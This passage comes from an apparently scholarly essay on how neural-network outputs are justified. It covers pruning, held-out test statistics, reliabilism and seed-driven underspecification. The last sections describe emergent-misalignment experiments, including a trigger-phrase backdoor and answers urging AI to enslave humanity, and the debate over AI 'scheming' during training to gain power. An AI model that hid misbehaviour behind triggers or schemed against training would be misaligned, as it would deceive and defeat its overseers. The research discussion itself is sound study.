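A network trained on random CIFAR-10 labels has a test error of about 90 percent, and so does a subnetwork that has learned nothing. That subnetwork therefore matches the full network by the definition, and the condition for successful pruning also holds, because the connected set then includes practically every setting of the weights. Matching shows only that one network is about as good as another, so it helps justify a learned function only if there is already reason to expect low error from the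 full network. Spelda and Stritecky add that a winning ticket must generalize well, but that requirement again depends on a test.

Frankle and colleagues found that defining stability by training error instead of test error made almost no difference for LeNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, although by this measure ResNet-50 became stable later and Inception-v3 did not become stable in the range they examined. If training stability reliably accompanied matching, it could give some evidence before anyone tests the network. But researchers know of the connection only from measuring test error on a few image datasets, so anyone who relies on it elsewhere must assume that the new problem resembles those. Training stability would still give no evidence about the full network's own error.

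Pruning has some support as a method. In Frankle and Carbin's control experiment, pruned networks with their original starting weights predicted better than equally sparse networks with new ones, even when both fitted the training data perfectly. This is a reason to keep the original starting weights when pruning similar networks trained on similar images. But this support is a track record within one domain, and it does not depend on the no-go argument.

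### Pruned networks and full networks

A justification for a winning ticket doesn't automatically apply to the full network, which is the version most people use. Spelda and Stritecky describe winning tickets as responsible for the full network's ability to generalize, but the experiments show only that a small part of the network can do well when trained alone. Frankle and Carbin suggest that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork, but they call this an untested conjecture.

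The pruned network also computes a different function, because it was trained separately. Two filters that each misclassify 5 percent of messages could disagree on anywhere from none to 10 percent of messages. Linear connectivity does not show that two networks compute the same function. Paul and colleagues found that each matching network at high sparsity was connected to the next, but the full network and the sparsest match may not be connected. Even connected networks can make different errors, because the definition requires only that the error stay low between them.

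The argument therefore covers a full network only if someone also shows that the network gives the same answers as its winning ticket. Comparing the two on many unlabeled inputs could test this, but it would justify trusting the full network only where the two agree.

### The sparsest match

Spelda and Stritecky say that pruning does not aim to produce the sparsest possible network. But they later suggest strengthening the justification with a principle from Gerhard Schurz, the philosopher who developed meta-induction. Under this principle, when several subnetworks have the same test error, people should discard all but the sparsest. This seems to bring back the preference for simplicity that the proposal was meant to replace.

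They could answer that sparsity only breaks ties between equally successful networks. That use is harmless, but it gives no reason to expect fewer errors from the sparsest network, so it adds nothing to the epistemic justification. The networks may also not be equally successful. LeNet was most accurate with 13.5 percent of its weights and only equaled the full network with 3.6 percent. Frankle and Carbin found the same pattern in other networks and compare it to a hill, with too much complexity on one side and too little on the other. Someone who always picks the sparsest network that does as well as the full one would pass over a more accurate network.

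A sparse network may have a shorter description, and Frankle and Carbin mention proofs that networks that compress further have tighter generalization bounds. But this is a general argument from compression, which Spelda and Stritecky want to avoid, and ordinary pruning may not compress a network enough to make the bound useful. Listing which 3.5 percent of LeNet's 266,000 weights remain takes about 58,000 bits. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, the simple description-length bound would then allow the true error to be as much as 0.58 above the training error. Storing the trained values of the remaining weights with 8 bits each raises this gap to about 0.88, just below the error rate of random guessing.

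Some of their other reasons for pruning are pragmatic rather than epistemic. They discuss MorphNet, an algorithm that removes units according to how much computation each one uses and then widens what is left. This can produce a network that saves energy or produces its output in time.

### Which facts do the justifying

Chemists can state the fact about elements that supports their inference about bismuth, and they can investigate it separately. A mask is a long list of connections, and Spelda and Stritecky do not say what fact about photographs any given mask expresses. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) explains that ordinary deep networks are usually too opaque for researchers to tell what a mask preserves. In the small artificial networks it studies, a winning ticket corresponds to places that are already close to the codes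 the trained network will use for parts of its task. If researchers could match a spam filter's winning ticket to codes in a similar way, they could check whether those codes reflect real features of spam.

Without such a check, the mask may depend on an accident of the training data. If a filter's training spam came mostly from one company, pruning could keep the connections that detect that company's address and remove the rest. The inductive risk would then lie in a fact about the training set rather than a fact about spam in general.

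Some evidence suggests that masks capture more than this. Spelda and Stritecky report that Morcos and colleagues found winning tickets on one collection of photographs and successfully reused them on others, and that tickets from larger collections transferred better. Other groups found reusable subnetworks in pretrained vision and language models. These results would be hard to explain if the masks reflected only the peculiarities of one data set. But the researchers retrained the subnetworks on the new data before testing them, so the results support using the same mask as a starting point for related tasks, not trusting an already learned function on data from a new source.

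A different example in their paper fits Norton's theory better. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the error of pruned networks from their depth, width and share of remaining weights, for one family of networks and one data set. The formula expresses a regularity that people can state, test and use to make predictions about networks of the same family that nobody has trained yet. Researchers have to measure the regularity again for a different architecture or data set. It justifies an estimate of a network's overall error, but not the particular function that the network has learned.

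### When the data change

Spelda and Stritecky concede that their justification holds only if the i.i.d. assumption is true of later examples as well as the training data. They call this "a strong inductive inference on data uniformity", and they find the same assumption in Norton's theory, which requires the facts of a domain to remain stable. Drawing conclusions about later examples from a held-out test also depends on this assumption, so their proposal assumes no less than ordinary testing does.

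If spammers change their methods, last year's test results no longer estimate the filter's error, and the mask is also adapted to those old messages. Someone can prune and retrain the network on new messages, but first they have to notice the change and label enough of them. When nobody can reasonably assume that the data will stay the same, Spelda and Stritecky give up localization and turn to Schurz's meta-induction, which weights competing models by their past success.

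## Tests on data held back from training

Spelda and Stritecky's justification for pruned networks depends on test error, which can support an unpruned network just as well. Practitioners mostly rely on test error directly. They set some examples aside, train the network on the rest, and count its mistakes on the ones they set aside.

Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that holding data back for a test leaves fewer examples for the network to learn from.

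### The margin for one function

Hoeffding's inequality, which earlier gave the margin for a single filter, has a short proof. Suppose a trained spam filter has true risk p and is tested on m new messages that satisfy the i.i.d. assumption. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the filter gets message i wrong and 0 otherwise, so the test error is the average of the Zᵢ.

For any positive number s, the test error exceeds p by at least ε exactly when e^(s(Z₁ + … + Zₘ − mp)) is at least e^(smε). A nonnegative quantity reaches a given level with a probability of at most its mean divided by that level. Because the messages are independent, the mean here is a product of m equal factors, and each factor is at most e^(s²/8) because every Zᵢ lies between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most

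e^(ms²/8 − smε).

This limit is lowest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2mε²). The same limit applies to a test error that is too low, so the probability of a difference of ε or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2mε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2m).

With 10,000 test messages and δ = 0.05, this gives the earlier margin of about 0.014. That margin has to cover every possible value of p, so it is wider than necessary for a good filter. If the filter makes 200 mistakes in 10,000, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.003.

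Training ends before the test begins, so the test evaluates one fixed function, and the formula that bounds the function's true error rate does not include the number of weights or the regularizer. The small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified 14.25 percent of 10,000 test images. If nobody used those images to design the network, its true error rate is between 12.9 and 15.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The version trained on random labels had a test error of about 90 percent. The test therefore distinguishes two functions with the same architecture and the same perfect training score, and it can support a learned function even if no principle behind the function's selection has support.

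### Using the same test again

The margin of 0.014 applies to one function chosen without looking at the test data. For 1,000 functions fixed in advance, the failure probabilities add up, and the margin rises to √(ln(40,000) / 20,000), or about 0.023. This wider margin covers all 1,000 functions at once, including the one with the best score, whose test error is usually lower than its true risk. If 1,000 filters all have a true risk of 10 percent and make their mistakes independently, the best of them will have a test error of about 9 percent.

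The problem is worse when people use test results to build the next filter. For example, someone could make 1,000 filters that answer by tossing coins, test each on the same 10,000 messages, and reverse the answers of every filter that scores below 50 percent. A majority vote of these filters will be right about 60 percent of the time on the test messages but no better than chance on new ones. This gap of 10 percentage points is far outside the margin for 1,000 filters because the final filter was built from the test results, which could have led to any of 2^1000 filters. The margin for that many is about 19 percentage points.

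Grote and colleagues conclude that designers can use a test set only once. This is slightly too strict, since a wider margin of error can cover any list of networks fixed in advance, but it is a good rule for designers who use each result to decide what to try next. Designers commonly compare candidates on a second held-out set and keep the test set for the end. Holding back the test set is harder with a public benchmark, where many groups see one another's scores and adjust their networks accordingly. The resulting overestimate of accuracy may be small, since most groups are not trying to exploit the test, but nobody can calculate the margin of error without knowing which networks the scores could have led people to try.

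### Leaks, copies and changed sources

The guarantee also fails if test examples get into the training data. Suppose 30 percent of the test messages leaked and a network with a true risk of 10 percent memorized them. Its test error will be about 7 percent. A larger test with the same proportion of leaked messages would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong value. Developers who train a language model on trillions of tokens of web text have trouble ruling out such leaks, because someone may have posted the questions and answers of a public test online, perhaps reworded or translated.

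Copies within the test make its error estimate less precise. If 10,000 spam messages come from 100 mass mailings of 100 nearly identical messages each, the filter will tend to get a whole mailing right or wrong. The test then contains about as much information as 100 independent messages, for which the margin is 0.14. If copies of the same mailings are also in the training data, the test error will be too low as well.

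Grote and colleagues note that statistical learning theory gives no guarantee when people use a network on data from a different source. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, gives examples from the Covid-19 pandemic. Systems that had predicted demand for products accurately became very inaccurate when people began buying masks and hand gel. Sudden purchases of garden equipment, which fraud detectors had treated as suspicious, were no longer a good sign of fraud.

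If a filter has a true risk of 5 percent and only a tenth of next year's mail is of an entirely new kind, its error rate could rise to as much as 14.5 percent, even if it handles the rest as well as before. Using the filter can itself change the mail, because spammers may rewrite their messages to get past it. As Norton would expect, any reason to think that future mail will resemble past mail has to come from facts about email and spammers, but those facts no longer have to explain why the network learned this function.

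### From a good test to a belief about the filter

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* notes that even when all the conditions hold, an independent test leaves the same problem of interpretation as training error. Such tests rarely mislead, but it does not yet follow that this filter is probably accurate.

A test can reject nearly all bad filters even though most of the filters it accepts are bad. Suppose an office has many filters. 1 in 100 has a true error rate of 2 percent, and the rest have a true error rate of 10 percent. The office tests each filter on 100 messages and accepts it if it makes at most four mistakes. About 95 percent of the good filters pass, compared with only 2.4 percent of the bad ones. Yet about 71 percent of the accepted filters are bad, because bad filters outnumbered good ones 99 to 1 before testing.

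Fisher's reasoning, which sets rare cases aside, fails in this office because good filters are even rarer than bad filters that pass. Neyman's policy, which here means treating accepted filters as good and rejected ones as bad, is wrong about only 2.4 percent of all filters but 71 percent of those the office installs.

A larger test makes the starting proportion of good filters much less important. With 10,000 messages and a limit of 400 mistakes, a bad filter passes with a probability below 10^−31. Even if only one filter in a million were good, an accepted filter would almost certainly be good. Fisher's reasoning is then safe unless someone starts with an extreme belief, such as a uniform prior over all labelings, under which a filter that made only 200 mistakes in 10,000 would have done so by luck.

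So inferring from the test result that the filter is accurate requires assuming that it had some small chance of being accurate before the test. This is much weaker than assuming that simple functions are usually right, and it seems hard to reject without giving up learning from experience altogether.

### Reliable over which cases

A filter's true risk is an average over messages. If 2 percent of someone's mail is in Welsh, a filter with a true risk of 2 percent could be wrong about every Welsh message and right about everything else. Whether a user is justified in believing a particular output may therefore depend on whether the filter's reliability is judged over all messages or only over similar ones, such as those in the same language.

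Tests on held-out data are important for reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The view suits neural networks because it doesn't require the believer to understand the process. A reliabilist can accept that a learned function justifies beliefs even if nobody can defend the choice of regularizer, and test error is an obvious way to estimate the function's reliability.

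Buijsman points out that almost every machine learning system is unreliable over all possible inputs. Many possible images show only static, for example, and most image networks cannot answer "I don't know". In one experiment he cites, a network recognized vehicles in their usual positions but misclassified them in 97 percent of possible poses, and it labeled an overturned school bus a snowplow. Since people can apparently get justified beliefs from such systems in ordinary use, he concludes that reliability must be judged locally, by how often the system is right when it leads to a belief with the same content from inputs similar to the actual one.

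This answer is sensible, but it makes a test less informative about any single output. If only 200 of the 10,000 test messages are in Welsh, the margin of error for Welsh messages is nearly 10 percentage points. The test also doesn't determine which messages are similar in the relevant way, so someone has to decide.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) defends a broader version called computational reliabilism. He understands reliability as a propensity to produce true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, not just a good record. People can recognize it by three types of indicator: technical performance (including validation and benchmarks), how well the system incorporates scientific concepts and expert knowledge, and how scientific and other communities assess it.

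Durán's main example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from more than 1,850 identity photographs. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.954, which means that it would rank a random photograph from the criminal group above a random one from the other group about 95 percent of the time. Durán takes this to mean that the network was right about 95 percent of the time, which is a different measure. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the original score was not just a result of its ability to fit any labels. Durán still denies that they were justified in believing anyone to be a criminal on the basis of facial features, because criminality is a social and legal concept that the network did not take into account.

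His verdict seems right, but the ordinary conditions on tests already explain much of it. A high score on photographs from one collection is evidence that a network can tell apart the two groups in that collection, but not that it can classify strangers, who come from a different source and are much less likely to have been convicted of a crime. The other indicators are most useful for noticing such gaps between what people tested and what they want to believe. Grote and colleagues doubt that the indicators can do more, because they rely on well-functioning standards in fields where machine learning is disrupting those standards. The theory may then presuppose the understanding of these systems that it is supposed to provide.

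Paul Humphreys also objected that a single egregious mistake, such as identifying the wrong person as a suspect, can be enough to stop regarding a system as reliable, even if it hardly changes the error rate. Durán (2025) replies in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that such mistakes occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and proposes conditions for suspending or revising trust in the system.

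A mistake seems to matter both for the harm it does and for what it shows about a system's wider faults, and this debate does not always separate the two. A wrongful accusation does great harm, which is a reason to demand a lower error rate before using the system, but the harm alone doesn't make the system's next output less likely to be true. Other mistakes are evidence that more errors will follow. A well-known network told wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the background. One husky misclassified for that reason suggests that the network will fail on many other photographs taken in snow.

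### Whether a test record is enough

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning but denies that a good test record is enough to justify it. He argues that the record of deep learning in general doesn't help, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. He also considers a particular network's record insufficient, because networks that pass the same test can behave differently later, and because events that would be very rare in normally distributed data are common in many real domains.

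The second reason is weaker than it looks. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of inputs, however many kinds of rare event it includes, because each message adds at most one mistake. A kind of message that makes up 1 in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a test of 10,000, but it can add at most 0.01 percentage points to the true risk. Rare events are a serious problem, and people need to know more than the error rate, when one mistake can do more harm than thousands of correct answers do good, or when the rare events become more common after the test.

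Duede also argues that trust in deep learning does not reduce to familiar kinds of trust, such as trust in instruments or in human experts. A mercury thermometer works by a known physical process, and a computer simulation follows a procedure based on theory, but scientists do not have comparable knowledge of how a network turns inputs into outputs. Human experts differ from networks in how their reasoning relates to the people who rely on them. Duede concludes that whatever justifies belief in a network's reliability is a new category for philosophy.

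Scientific claims that depend on how a network works may require knowledge of its mechanism to be justified. But a user who only wants to know how often a spam filter errs on mail from the same source as the test messages can learn this from the test, just as people could learn that an unfamiliar thermometer is accurate by checking it against others. Knowledge of the mechanism becomes important when they want to use the filter or the thermometer outside the tested range.

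### Rejection without support

Karl Popper held that observations can refute a general claim, as a white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black, but can never establish one. A strict follower of Popper could say that no learned function ever gains inductive support, however well it does on tests. The same would be true of every scientific theory, so this objection would not be specific to neural networks.

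In *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, Buchholz and Raidl (2022) apply Imre Lakatos's later version of Popper's view to training. For Lakatos, scientists reject a theory only when they have a better one. In this account, the architecture is fixed background knowledge and each setting of the weights is a hypothesis, which training rejects when a new setting has a lower average error on the training data. Averaging over all the examples keeps a few faulty ones from determining which hypothesis is rejected. The tendency of gradient descent toward small weights corresponds to Popper's advice to replace a rejected hypothesis with the simplest one that fits the evidence.

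Training is only loosely comparable to Popper's falsification. Stochastic gradient descent keeps every update, including those that raise the total training error, so it does not reject a setting because a better one has appeared. More importantly, this kind of falsification uses the same training data at every step, as Buchholz and Raidl acknowledge. The networks that memorized random labels passed this test as well as any others but predicted no better than chance on new data. Popper wanted scientists to look for new evidence that might refute their hypotheses, and a held-out test is much closer to that than training is.

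Buchholz and Raidl do not deny that networks can have inductive support. They say that when a new setting fits better, this is "regarded as evidence for the falsifying hypothesis". In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) argues that even a follower of Popper has to admit an inductive component in machine learning. Popper allowed that evidence can corroborate some hypotheses more than others, and Andrews thinks this pushes him toward an inductive account of science.

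Strict falsificationism is especially hard to maintain for claims about error rates. No test result logically contradicts the claim that a filter's true risk is above 5 percent, so a falsificationist needs a convention for rejecting it, such as rejecting claims that make the result very improbable. Suppose the filter makes 300 mistakes on 10,000 test messages. If its true risk were above 5 percent, the probability of so few mistakes would be below 1 in 2,900. Anyone who rejects the claim on this basis has accepted that the true risk is at most 5 percent, which is the kind of support that Popper's followers wanted to avoid. Claims about how often a filter errs therefore lack the asymmetry of universal claims, such as those about all ravens, which are much easier to refute than to support.

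### Outputs as suggestions

Some philosophers avoid the problem by distinguishing discovery from justification. A chemist who gets an idea from a dream can confirm it in the laboratory, whether or not dreams are a reliable source of ideas about chemistry. Duede notes that a network's opacity is similarly irrelevant when people can verify its outputs independently. Opacity becomes a problem when they treat an output as a claim that they could justify only by evaluating how the network produced it.

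In a 2021 study of knots, mathematicians suspected that certain geometric properties of a knot were connected to an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric properties, and its accuracy of about 78 percent convinced them that the connection existed. They then measured how strongly each input affected the network's error and identified the three that mattered most. They used these three to formulate a conjecture, found counterexamples, and proved a corrected version. The proof does not rely on the network, so the theorem would be just as certain if the function the network learned were unjustified.

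This approach works when people can check an output by other means with reasonable effort. A spam filter would be useless if its owner had to read every message to check the results, so the owner has to accept its outputs unchecked and needs a reason to expect them to be right. Even the mathematicians relied on a modest inductive inference from the network's accuracy, since a score no better than chance would have given them little reason to look for a theorem there.

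## Networks with equal scores that disagree

Two networks can get the same score on a held-out test and still give different answers on other kinds of input. When that happens, the test gives no reason to prefer either network. Researchers can observe this by training a network many times and changing only the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

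### Fifty copies of one image network

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many functions that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on another image collection, with different seeds and starting values for the new weights.

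They then gave both groups stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen way. Two of the tests pixelate ImageNet photographs or alter their contrast, and a third, ObjectNet, has familiar objects in unusual settings. These are the average accuracies in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in parentheses:

| Network | ImageNet | Pixelated | Altered contrast | ObjectNet |
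|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 (0.1) | 19.7 (2.4) | 9.1 (0.8) | 25.9 (0.2) |
| BiT | 86.2 (0.1) | 55.5 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies' scores varied up to 24 times as much on altered photographs as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on altered ones. Still, every ResNet did badly on pixelated photographs, so most of the drop in score came from the change in the images and only a small part from the seed.

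Average scores also don't show how often networks disagree. Two ResNets typically disagreed about 16 percent of the ordinary test photographs and 51 percent of those in ObjectNet. When two networks disagree about a photograph, at most one of them is right, so their average accuracy on such photographs cannot exceed 50 percent. Someone who has only one of the networks cannot tell which photographs the two disagree about.

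The medical results are more tentative. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type that was not in the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images from that camera did not easily explain the difference. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier seemed to vary more than chance would explain on one of four skin types (p = 0.03). One such result in four comparisons is weak evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory.

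They distinguish underspecification from the more familiar problem of shortcuts that improve test scores. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they consider cancerous. A network that relies on the marks gets a better test score, so every copy tends to learn to use them. With underspecification, a network without the fault would score just as well, but whether training produces one depends on luck. Correcting the fault therefore need not reduce the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

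### One hundred runs of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, did a similar experiment with BERT, an early language model from Google. They fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Every run began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small output layer and the order of the training examples.

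All 100 networks answered between 83.6 and 84.8 percent of 9,815 held-out examples correctly, and any two gave the same answer on an average of 93.1 percent of them. McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on sentences where a common shortcut fails. The shortcut assumes that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent and averaged 19 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. On a similar set with prepositional phrases, accuracy ranged from 4 to 76 percent.

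Their explanation is that many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and small accidents determine which one training reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports supporting evidence from Juneja and colleagues, who found that the networks that were relatively successful on these sentences and those that relied on the shortcut lie in separate regions of low loss.

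Networks trained with different seeds can score differently on a test set even when their true error rates are nearly the same. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compares 1,000 fine-tuning runs of a smaller BERT with 1,000 of a larger one. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. After correcting for the limited size of the test set, the estimated standard deviations of the true error rates were 0.21 and 2.08 points. An unusually good score from a smaller BERT is therefore mostly luck with the test examples, while most of the variation among the larger models reflects differences in their true error rates.

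### How data, architecture and seed select a rule

In these experiments, researchers changed the seed but not the data. Later experiments varied both, using a task in which two simple rules fit every relevant training example. The network has to turn a statement such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question. It can move the first auxiliary verb to the front or move the auxiliary of the main clause, as English requires. Both rules give "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" They give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a kind of sentence missing from the question examples in training.

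Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained networks from 50 seeds on each of several mixtures of data. Every network scored 100 percent on held-out ambiguous questions. The rule a network learned depended on the statements it had to repeat in a second task. When none of these statements had a clause such as "who doesn't sing" interrupting the main clause, no seed led to the English rule. When all of them had one, most seeds led to it. When only some had one, different seeds led to different rules. Some networks never settled on a rule, but those that did scored about 0 or about 100 percent on the questions that distinguish the two rules.

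The results also depended on how many sentence structures appeared in the statements the networks had to repeat. With fewer than 5, the networks memorized the structures. With 5 to 20 they were unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably learned the English rule.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used 80 seeds for each setting and varied the number of layers. With three layers, the networks scored around 70 percent on the distinguishing questions, so they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100 percent and some scored 0. Adding layers made the networks more likely to follow a rule consistently, but they did not all follow the same one.

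They found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model. They replaced the weights of its last attention layer and output layer with random ones, then trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5 percent of the data, most of the 80 versions scored close to zero on a standard multiple-choice test. At 10 percent, the scores formed two clusters, and above 20 percent, all the versions did at least about as well as guessing. A model three times as large showed no such split at 10 percent. The split is weaker evidence about the rules networks learn, because the low-scoring versions had mainly failed to learn the answer format.

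Architecture and training objective also affect which rule a network learns. Qin and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks with a built-in tree structure consistently learn the English rule, and that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, do so only when trained to predict text.

Other recent studies found less variation. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares language models on 34 grammatical phenomena, using three seeds for each of 96 training configurations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, and nine out of ten gaps were at most 0.160. But a comparison of three seeds can easily miss that some seeds lead to a different rule. If one seed in five does, there is a 52 percent chance that all three will agree. The scale also compresses differences between scores at or below chance, where some of the largest differences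 between McCoy's networks occurred.

Larger language models seem to be less sensitive to the random seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far the predictions of models trained with different seeds diverge. Late in training, larger models became more alike again, while the smallest never did. Models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, which fits the idea that the seed matters most where the data constrain predictions least.

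Networks that behave alike may also work differently inside. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that copies of a very small language model learned to distinguish word meanings at a similar pace, but the components most important for this were in different layers. So someone who has examined one copy cannot assume that another works the same way.

### What an equal score leaves unsupported

Suppose 60 of 80 networks trained in the same way follow the English rule and 20 follow the other. Someone who trains another network this way has reason to think it has about a 75 percent chance of following the English rule. This supports the method. A score of 100 percent on ambiguous questions would not change that probability, because both kinds of network always get that score. The new network's answer to one question that distinguishes the rules would nearly settle which one it follows.

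The ordinary test still supports the network's answers to ambiguous questions, and it does so equally whichever rule the network follows. Support for its answers to other questions can come only from a test that includes such questions or from knowledge of how the network or the domain works.

Choosing the seed that does best on a stress test, such as one for certified robustness, doesn't always help. A network is certified robust on an image if there is a proof that no sufficiently small alteration to the image changes the network's answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that for handwritten digits, the seeds that were most robust on one test set were also the most robust on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6 percent. For another collection, Mars Frost, the correlation was weak, so the best seed on the first test set could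 be ordinary on the second.

Deciding which inputs are similar enough to the tested ones, as with the Welsh messages, is a form of the reference class problem. Buchholz (2023) argues in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* that some deep networks can overcome the usual trade-off between using closely similar cases and having plenty of data, because they use many features at once without overfitting. That may improve predictions on average, but it does not settle what to believe about a single case when two networks with the same features, data and accuracy disagree about it.

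### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior far outside the subject of its training data. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

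A second model rated about 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers to eight questions chosen for the main test as misaligned. Some recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent, so the fine-tuned model usually behaved normally.

Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. In another version of the training data, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the user's message contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers almost exclusively when the phrase was present, so a test without the phrase would have missed the problem.

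The model refused harmful requests much more often than models that researchers had trained to comply with them, which suggests that fine-tuning did not cause the misaligned answers simply by wearing away earlier safety training. Researchers at OpenAI proposed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already learned from its pretraining text. They found an internal feature associated with morally questionable characters, and they could increase or reduce the misaligned answers by strengthening or weakening it.

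Turner, Soligo and colleagues offered an explanation based on how easily training finds each solution. They found that a model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give such advice while otherwise behaving normally, but only if they added a penalty for changing its behavior elsewhere. Without the penalty, training found a solution that changed the model's behavior more broadly and fit the data with smaller changes to the weights. This is compatible with the earlier explanation, which concerns what changes inside the model rather than why training makes that change.

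If Turner and Soligo's group is right, a preference for small weight changes led to the broad model, which nobody wanted. The same kind of preference makes the smallest-norm fit a good one in some linear problems. A held-out test on more medical questions could not have distinguished the broad model from the narrow one, since both would give bad advice there.

### Whether values fill the gap

Some philosophers conclude from underdetermination that machine learning must involve values. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* discusses two versions of this argument. Gabbrielle Johnson (2024) starts from the premise that data never determine a general conclusion, so every learner also needs canons of inference, such as simplicity or consistency with accepted theories. She argues that people cannot justify or apply these canons without relying on social and political values. One of her examples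 is a sleeping drug approved after trials that ignored metabolic differences between men and women. Treating men's metabolism as the standard looked like an innocent simplification, but it led women to take doses that were too high.

Ravit Dotan (2021) argues from the no-free-lunch theorems that, without assumptions, accuracy cannot favor one hypothesis over another. Anyone who appeals to simplicity or another epistemic virtue therefore has to justify it on grounds other than accuracy. Dotan concludes that non-epistemic values are natural candidates for those grounds.

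Sterkenburg considers both arguments too quick. A designer can have an epistemic reason for choosing a model class, because the choice can rest on beliefs about the domain and aim at accurate prediction. For example, Yann LeCun and colleagues used a convolutional network to read handwritten digits in 1989 because a pattern detector that is useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in others. Sterkenburg adds that if Hume was right and no inductive assumption has an ultimate justification, then social values cannot provide one either.

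Sterkenburg agrees, however, that putting epistemic reasons into practice involves other judgments. LeCun's group wanted few misclassified digits, but gradient descent needs a smoother measure of error, so they minimized the squared error instead. The evidence did not determine that choice or their choice of starting weights. Sterkenburg also accepts that values influence which problem people work on, which data they collect and when they consider a finished network good enough. He leaves open whether convenience belongs in the same category as ethical and social values.

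His position seems right about design, but the choice of a seed doesn't fit either side of the dispute. Usually nobody has an epistemic or ethical reason to use one seed instead of another, so which rule the network learns is an accident. Values matter more in deciding what to test. Concern for patients with a particular skin type is a good reason to check a classifier on photographs of them, but only the results of that check can give us reason to believe the classifier is accurate for them.

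### Counting the goals a system might have

A dispute about the goals of future AI systems raises the same problem. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the possibility of "scheming", in which a system behaves well during training to gain power later. One argument he considers is that far more goals would give a system a reason to scheme than would lead it to behave well for the reasons its designers intended. Training that rewards only good behavior therefore seems likely to produce a goal that gives the system a reason to scheme. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, in which the large number of such goals is a reason to take scheming seriously but does not determine its probability.

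Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalize. Almost all the functions that fit a training set do badly on new inputs, as the earlier count of labelings illustrates, yet trained networks often predict well. In their view, the mistake is to treat every possibility as equally probable. They also doubt that a network contains a separate component that holds a goal, which training could fill with any of the possible goals.

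Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that they should have counted settings of the weights, or programs, instead of functions. As the experiments with random weights showed, this gives simple functions a much larger share, so the count no longer predicts that networks fail to generalize. Counting remains a usable method, but the conclusion about scheming now depends on how the settings or programs are distributed among functions.

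Suppose a goal that takes K bits to specify has a weight of 2^−K. Suppose also that the intended goal takes 20 bits and that about a million (2^20) other goals would lead to scheming. If each of those takes 45 bits, the intended goal is 32 times as probable as all of them together. If each takes 35 bits, the same number of scheming goals is together 32 times as probable as the intended goal.

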